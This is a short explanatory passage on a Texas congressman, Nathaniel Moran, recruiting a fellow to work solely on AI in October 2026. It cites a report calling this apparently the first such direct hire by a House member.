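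Individual legislators are starting to hire their own AI staff. In October 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for a fellow to work only on AI. According to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, this appears to be the first time a House member has recruited directly for such a post. The fellow will answer to Moran rather than to an outside programme, but the job will last only as long as Moran holds his seat and wants to keep the post.
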